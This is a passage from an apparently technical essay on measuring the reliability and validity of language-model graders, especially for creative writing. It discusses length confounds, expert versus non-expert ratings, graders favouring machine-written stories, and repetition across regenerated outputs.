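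The sensitivity figures may be somewhat too low, since a grader's score can change slightly without crossing the cut-off. The human labels were also essential. The researchers dropped padding and added explanation, which they had intended as harmless edits, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the meaning had changed. Finding edits that everyone regards as harmless would be at least as hard for a story. Some damaging edits are easier to find, such as deleting the last page or swapping two scenes so that the plot no longer makes sense.

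**Controls for length and style.** Tiwari compares the ordinary correlation between grader and human scores with the partial correlation, which removes what both share with length. Suppose the grader's scores correlate at 0.50 with human scores and 0.70 with length, and the human scores correlate at 0.60 with length. The partial correlation is

(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.14

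Most of the apparent agreement then comes from length. That is a problem if people overrate long answers. It is less of a problem if the longer answers are more complete, in which case controlling for length also removes some of the real differences in quality. The calculation doesn't show which is the case. An experiment that changes the length without changing the content is more informative, if such an edit is possible.

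Chen and colleagues trained a baseline predictor that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, to guess which of two answers people had preferred. On MT-Bench it was right 67.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A grader's 70% agreement with those human votes is therefore little evidence that it measures more than length and formatting. Trying to remove the length clue can also reverse it. In RewardBench, a test for reward models, the preferred answers are deliberately not longer in general, and as a result always choosing the shorter answer is correct 59.7% of the time.

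### Reliability as a first gate

It makes practical sense to check reliability before validity, because re-scoring needs no human labels and costs little, while a validity study may take weeks of expert time. If a grader's re-scoring reliability is 0.55, the attenuation bound limits the correlation between its single scores and a perfect criterion to 0.74. A developer who needs 0.80 can reject that design without hiring experts. Jung and colleagues likewise write that a high ICC is a sign of reliability but not necessarily of validity, whereas a low ICC counts against both.

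Their rule works because they re-scored the same transcripts, but it fails if a developer applies it to a regeneration ICC. A threshold of 0.75 would then reject the perfect grader, whose ICC is 0.25, and accept the one that is never given the stories. A low regeneration ICC is a reason to replace the grader only if re-scoring shows that the grader causes the variation.

Continuing to raise the threshold, or choosing the grader with the highest reliability, would also be a mistake. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA repeated its scores more often than Qwen but had a lower correlation with human scores, although the intervals overlap. Suppose one grader has a re-scoring reliability of 0.55 and its true scores correlate with quality at 0.90, while a second repeats its scores perfectly but correlates with quality at only 0.40. The first grader's single scores still correlate with quality at 0.67. Averaging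 four scorings of each output raises that to 0.82 but leaves the second grader at 0.40, because its repeated scores are identical.

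## Creative and subjective writing: when there is no agreed right score

Experts largely agree on what a right exam answer contains, so their judgments can be used to check a grader. Readers agree much less about the quality of stories, so anyone testing whether a grader measures it first has to decide whose opinions count, and then find out how much those people agree.

### Expert agreement as a definition of creativity

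In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the Consensual Assessment Technique for judging creative work that has no agreed right score. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) calls it the most common way to evaluate creativity. Amabile defined a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Appropriate observers are people who know the field, such as poets for poems. They work alone and in random order, compare the works with one another instead of with an absolute standard, and get no definition of creativity from the researcher. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check that the creativity ratings don't just measure how well made the works are.

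On this definition, agreement between judges seems to establish validity, rather than being only a precondition for it. Amabile argued that if suitable judges independently agree that a poem is creative, there is no further standard by which they could be wrong, so their reliability amounts to construct validity.

This argument doesn't apply to a regeneration ICC, which describes the consistency of a single grader. It doesn't easily extend to a panel of language models either. The models have learned from much the same text, so their judgements are not independent in Amabile's sense, and they usually share a rubric that could produce the agreement by itself. A validity study still has to find out whether they are appropriate observers.

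Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme (2019) criticised the statistics behind the technique. Researchers who use it typically average the judges' ratings and report Cronbach's alpha, which describes the consistency of that average and rises with the number of judges. If one judge's rating has a reliability of only 0.30, ten judges together reach 0.81, so judges can disagree a good deal and still produce a respectable alpha. A plain average also gives discerning and indiscriminate judges equal weight, and it treats all differences between judges as error, although much of the variation may reflect considered opinion.

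Their alternative, judge response theory, uses models from educational testing to estimate how severe each judge is and how sharply each distinguishes good work from bad. This improves the estimate of the judges' shared assessment, but in its simplest form the method still places every work on one scale.

### What an average keeps and loses

A reader's rating of a story can be split up in the same way as a grader's score:

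rating = grand mean + story effect + reader's offset + reader's taste for this story + noise

Averaging over many readers cancels the last three terms and keeps the story effect. In the sense of measurement theory, a true score therefore exists as soon as someone specifies the population of readers. It need not match anyone's actual opinion. Suppose six readers rate two stories:

| | Ratings | Average |
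|---|---|---|
| Story A | 6, 6, 5, 7, 6, 6 | 6 |
| Story B | 9, 9, 10, 2, 3, 3 | 6 |

A grader that predicts the average perfectly gives both stories a 6, but an editor of an experimental magazine would want to know that three people loved Story B.

The true score also changes with the population. Ismayilzada and colleagues had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of about five sentences around three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After removing unusable stories they had 431. Two graduate students of psychology with experience of creative writing served as experts and rated all of them. Non-experts rated 273 stories, with five readers for each, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated the full set. None of the human raters knew who or what had written a story. These are the average creativity ratings on a 5-point scale:

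| Raters | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

Weighting the experts and non-experts equally would give averages of 3.02 for the human stories and 2.99 for the machine stories. A reader would conclude that the two kinds of story were equally creative, even though the two groups of raters each saw a difference of more than a point, but in opposite directions.

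The experts may have marked down the machine stories partly because they recognised them as a machine's. They guessed correctly whether a person or a machine had written a story 94% of the time. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the machine stories.

The groups also seem to have valued different qualities. Experts gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed from that of other stories written to the same cue words. Non-experts and language models rated such stories lower and favoured stories that used more distinct words. Because the machine stories were longer and more alike, these patterns may partly reflect each group's preference for human or machine stories. Even so, a claim of "agreement with human ratings" is unclear here unless it specifies which group of humans gave the ratings.

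### Graders that agree with one another

Judged by agreement alone, the language models were the best raters in the study. Their ICCs ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts and 0.43 to 0.71 for the non-experts. Both groups' ranges also include guesses about authorship, for which the models' ICC was only 0.43.

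The published means and standard deviations show how misleading this agreement could be. If half the stories were human-written and half machine-written, and the models' average creativity ratings were unrelated to the experts' within each source, the two sets of ratings would correlate at about −0.55 overall. Even if the models ranked the stories within each source exactly as the experts did, the overall correlation would be about −0.12. The models' ratings would correlate with the non-experts' at about 0.50 even if the two were unrelated within each source.

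The same preference inflates the agreement among the models. The gap between human and machine stories accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the models' average creativity rating. An ICC of 0.90 over all the stories would therefore correspond to only 0.71 to 0.74 among stories from the same source, depending on whether the ICC describes the panel's average or a single model. The within-source figure is the relevant one for a regeneration study, because all of its text is machine-written.

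The models' ratings also barely distinguished between the four qualities in the rubric. Ratings of different qualities correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 for the models, compared with 0.64 to 0.74 for the non-experts. A developer could therefore report a high ICC for each of the four qualities while having measured little more than one quality.

### Stories by newer models

The graders in that study date from 2024. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used stories by more recent models. They took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, and had five language models write 20 stories each: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A total of 115 people, from professors to readers with no academic background, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing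 their source. The grader, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each quality in a separate call, and the researchers ran the whole process three times.

They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares stories two at a time. It is 1 if the grader and the readers put every pair in the same order, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance. The last column of the table gives this correlation for the human stories.

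| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Grader, human stories | Grader, machine stories | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |

Elaboration, the amount of detail and development, had the highest correlation of the 11 qualities. Without ties, a correlation of 0.23 would mean the grader and the readers ordered about 62% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. The grader did no better than guessing on surprise, and the correlations for effectiveness, novelty and usefulness were also not statistically significant.

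The readers rated the machine stories significantly higher than the human ones on authenticity and elaboration, with no clear difference on the other nine qualities. Those nine may be real ties, or readers' opposing preferences may have cancelled out, as those of the experts and non-experts would have in the 2024 study. The grader scored the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference, but no Llama model wrote any of the stories, so the grader must favour machine writing more generally.

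The grader gave every machine story a 5 on six qualities, including creativity and originality. A regeneration study using this grader on similar stories would have perfect agreement and an undefined ICC.

The grader's creativity ratings also seem to measure something different from the readers'. The readers' ratings were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the grader's were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise.

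Several features of the study may make the grader look worse than it is. Its scores for the human stories were so close to the top of the scale that they barely distinguished one story from another. If they were whole numbers, at most ten of the 100 stories got less than a 5 for creativity. The readers' ratings were also noisy. Each story had only 2.21 readers on average, and different people read different stories, so a story could get low ratings because its readers were strict. Suppose a single rating had a reliability of 0.25. The average of 2.21 ratings would then have a reliability of about 0.42, and by the attenuation bound even an error-free grader could reach a correlation of only 0.65.

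Translation may also have made the comparison less clear. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, every story was available in both languages, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones. Llama 3.3 is also an older open model, which the researchers chose partly because they lacked computing power. The result is strong evidence against this grader with this rubric, but weaker evidence against graders in general.

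Fixed metrics did no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording does not appear on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' creativity ratings.

### A strict cut-off and a question asked two ways

Not all graders prefer machine writing. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared 150 film plots by people with 150 by language models, labelling the human ones creative and the machine ones uncreative. Their best grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the human plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and the machine plots 2.02.

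They nevertheless report an accuracy of 0.51, about the same as guessing, because they counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Just three of the 300 plots passed, all written by people. The averages and spreads suggest that the scores rank the plots much better than that. If the scores were roughly normal, the human plot would have the higher score in about 76% of random pairs. When people checked pairs from the study's three datasets, they picked the item labelled creative 73% of the time. The label is doubtful, though, because it is based on who wrote the plot rather than on anyone's opinion of it.

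Lu and colleagues also found poor reliability. Judgements of the same item were consistent across three runs only 40% of the time. In a separate task about unusual solutions to practical problems, asking whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional produced contradictory verdicts for about 20% of the solutions.

### Results for each source in Persian

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026, *CLIN*) report results separately for human and machine texts. Their 200 Persian literary texts were often a single sentence long, such as a metaphor about longing. People wrote half of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, wrote the rest. Five readers and seven language models rated every text from 1 to 3 on six qualities. The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation between a model's scores and the readers' average.

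| Quality | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The graders did best on originality, elaboration and fluency (here, the variety of ideas in a text), which have fairly concrete definitions. Their scores for attractiveness were almost unrelated to readers' judgments. For overall creativity, the correlation was much lower on machine-written texts, which are what a regeneration study scores.

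Giving the grader examples of human ratings, taking a majority vote of three models, and having models debate the scores did not consistently help. Voting should have helped if random noise had been the main problem. The paper's own simple measures, based on word statistics, matched or beat the best grader on the three concrete qualities. The graders' moderate success on those qualities may therefore not require any understanding of the text beyond its word statistics.

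### Short ideas and a point of comparison

Graders have done better with short ideas. In the alternative uses task, people list unusual uses for an object such as a fork. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3.6-27B's scores for 139 such uses with those of two human raters. For originality, the consistency ICC was 0.568 between the model and the average of the two raters, and 0.677 between the raters themselves. The researchers conclude that the model recovers about 84% of human agreement.

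That comparison slightly favours the grader, because an average of two ratings is less noisy than one. Compared with each person separately, the grader had ICCs of 0.480 and 0.575, which average about 78% of the human figure, still a good result for an open model of moderate size. For usefulness and surprise, the grader reached only 58% and 66% of human agreement by the original method.

Agreement between two people is also the wrong upper limit for a grader compared with the average of several people, because the grader can agree with that average more than the people agree with each other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls agreement between two people the practical ceiling, on the reasoning that a grader can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree among themselves. But in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026),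 where three people rated short research ideas, the grader did so for local novelty, meaning how an idea differs from a given set of papers. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.42 on average, while the grader correlated at 0.68 with the average of all three.

The attenuation bound for the readers' average is a better limit. The last column of the next table applies this bound approximately to the rank correlations from both studies.

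| Task and quality | One person with another | Grader with the average | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses, originality | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Alternative uses, usefulness | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Alternative uses, surprise | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Research ideas, local novelty | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Research ideas, global novelty | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Research ideas, quality | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

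Readers barely agreed with one another on global novelty, and the grader's correlation with them was close to the highest that their disagreement allowed. They agreed moderately on the quality of the same ideas, but there the grader's correlation was far below the limit. Disagreement among readers can therefore explain a low correlation for novelty but not for quality.

Schapiro and colleagues also compared their panel of three language models with a person. One of the researchers rated 60 analogies and blends without seeing the panel's verdicts or which model had produced each item. Across 150 judgements, this rater agreed with the panel's majority 66% of the time. Agreement was 75% on the 96 judgements where the panel was unanimous, which implies only 50% on the other 54. Unanimity was therefore a useful sign that a person would agree, while split verdicts needed a human check. This evidence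 is limited because it comes from a single rater who also worked on the benchmark.

Brevity alone does not explain these better results. The Persian texts were as short as many of the ideas, yet their readers and graders disagreed almost completely about attractiveness. Research questions are also short, and *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found severe disagreement about them. Two experts and two graders compared 50 questions by GPT-5.5 with reference questions based on real authors' work, and chose the less obvious question in each pair. The experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and the graders 52%, but agreement between an expert and a grader was as low as 22%. One expert preferred the reference question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%, whereas the graders preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% and 52%. The paper suggests that the graders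 rewarded wording that explicitly mentions a gap in the research.

A more likely explanation is that the successful cases give the rater something definite to compare the idea with. A fork has well-known uses, local novelty refers to particular papers, and the blending task asks whether one description fits two things. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* fits this explanation, since both people and the grader agreed best on image generation, its only task with an external target, and less well on the open-ended tasks. A story has no such reference, because whether a twist is surprising depends on what the story has led a reader to expect and on what that reader has read. An alternative use is also only a few words long, which leaves little room for ornate prose that could raise the score from a grader biased toward that style. None of these studies tests the explanation directly, for example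 by scoring the same ideas with and without a point of comparison.

### When every regeneration is the same story

Even if the grader agreed perfectly with readers, scores for regenerated outputs could agree because the outputs are alike. Suppose the prompt variance is 1 and the grader noise variance is 0.5. A model that writes stories of varying quality, with a generation variance of 1.5, has a regeneration ICC of 1/3, or 0.33. With the same grader noise, the ICC rises to 1/1.6, or 0.63, for a model that writes nearly the same story every time and has a generation variance of 0.1.

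A grader that reads one story at a time can't detect repetition across stories. If all ten stories end with the lighthouse keeper burning the letter and walking into the sea, each may deserve an 8 for originality when read alone, but someone who read them in a row would stop finding them original after the second.

Variety in content and variation in score are separate things, so there are four possibilities:

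| | Scores agree | Scores differ |
|---|---|---|
| Stories alike | The model repeats itself | The grader is noisy or reacts to small changes in wording |
| Stories different | The model writes varied stories of similar quality | Quality is uneven, or the grader is noisy |

A developer would usually prefer varied stories of similar quality to ten copies of one plot, yet the ICC may be the same for both. For example, the originality scores of the plastic-bottle answers that Haase and colleagues collected imply an ICC of about 0.89, but that doesn't show whether the answers gave different uses of equal originality or repeated the same ones.

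Measurements of the text itself suggest that repetition is common. Moon and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B answer each of a set of open-ended questions 50 times and converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity between two answers to the same question was 0.946, where 1 means identical. The Vendi score, an estimate of the effective number of distinct answers in a set, was 1.39 for the 50 answers. Answers to one question share a topic, so they would look similar even if they differed in interesting ways, but the model was capable of more variety. When it was asked to answer as five deliberately different characters, the similarity fell to 0.798 and the Vendi score rose to 2.81, while 99.2% of the answers were still valid. On the alternative uses task, the same method raised originality by 26% and lowered the usefulness score only from 4.30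 to 4.08.

Machine-written stories contain similar repetition. In the 2024 study, the phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the machine stories, while the most frequent five-word phrases in the human stories occurred twice. Lu and colleagues found machine plots in which someone's life or journey "takes a turn when" something happens. Tutone and colleagues told their models to vary story length at random, because repeated requests tend to produce texts of almost identical length.

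Switching to another model may not bring much variety either. Schapiro and colleagues found that one in five concepts invented by a model shared at least two properties with a concept another model invented for the same task. Asked to blend opera with documentary film, one model proposed a "testimony opera" and another a "docu-opera", both built from archive footage and sung testimony. The overlap depends heavily on the task, as it was 37.3% for blends but 2.6% for analogies.

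Their benchmark accounts for this by scoring originality against a pool of answers, counting an element as original only if it is far from the nearest elements in other answers to the same item. A regeneration study could do the same with a model's own outputs, or report their average similarity alongside the ICC. Neither measure replaces reading the stories together, because both can understate the similarity between two stories that tell the same plot in different words.

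How much variety is desirable depends on the use. Variety across outputs matters less to a person who asks for one bedtime story and sees only that one than to a publisher who commissions fifty, or a developer who will train their next model on them.

### Readers for a creative-writing grader

Testing a grader of stories against human ratings requires enough readers. Using the agreement between people in the study of research ideas, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that an average rating would need four raters for quality, six for local novelty and 24 for global novelty to reach a reliability of 0.80. The number needed for a particular kind of story is unknown until someone runs a pilot, but the 2.21 readers per story in Tutone and colleagues' study are probably too few. If every reader rates the same stories, the researcher can also tell whether a low score comes from a strict reader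 or a weak story, which is impossible when each story has its own readers.

The study should report the readers' reliability alongside the grader's correlation with them, and specify whether that reliability is for a single reader or for the readers' average. It should report results separately for different kinds of reader, such as editors and the intended audience, at least until their averages are shown to agree. The spread of ratings for each story is also worth publishing, because it shows which stories readers disagree about.

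Human and machine stories need separate results, because a grader can get a high correlation, or a negative one, just by scoring one source higher. If the grader will be used to compare several models, it needs to be checked on each model's stories separately. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* does this by comparing its grader with people once for texts made with GPT models and once for texts made with Claude models.

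The most useful texts for a regeneration study are several outputs of the same model for the same prompt. Suppose six readers each rate two regenerated stories for each of 60 prompts, which takes 720 readings. If the grader's scores for the 120 stories correlate with the readers' average at 0.50, the 95% interval is at best about 0.35 to 0.62, which is enough to tell a moderate relationship from none. Researchers can also use the 60 pairs to check whether the grader prefers the same story as the readers, but this is harder to establish because a grader that guessed could agree with the readers on anywhere from 37% to 63% of the pairs. A developer who plans to generate many stories and keep the highest-scoring one needs a grader that can pick the story readers prefer, and would need several hundred pairs to detect a modest ability to do so.
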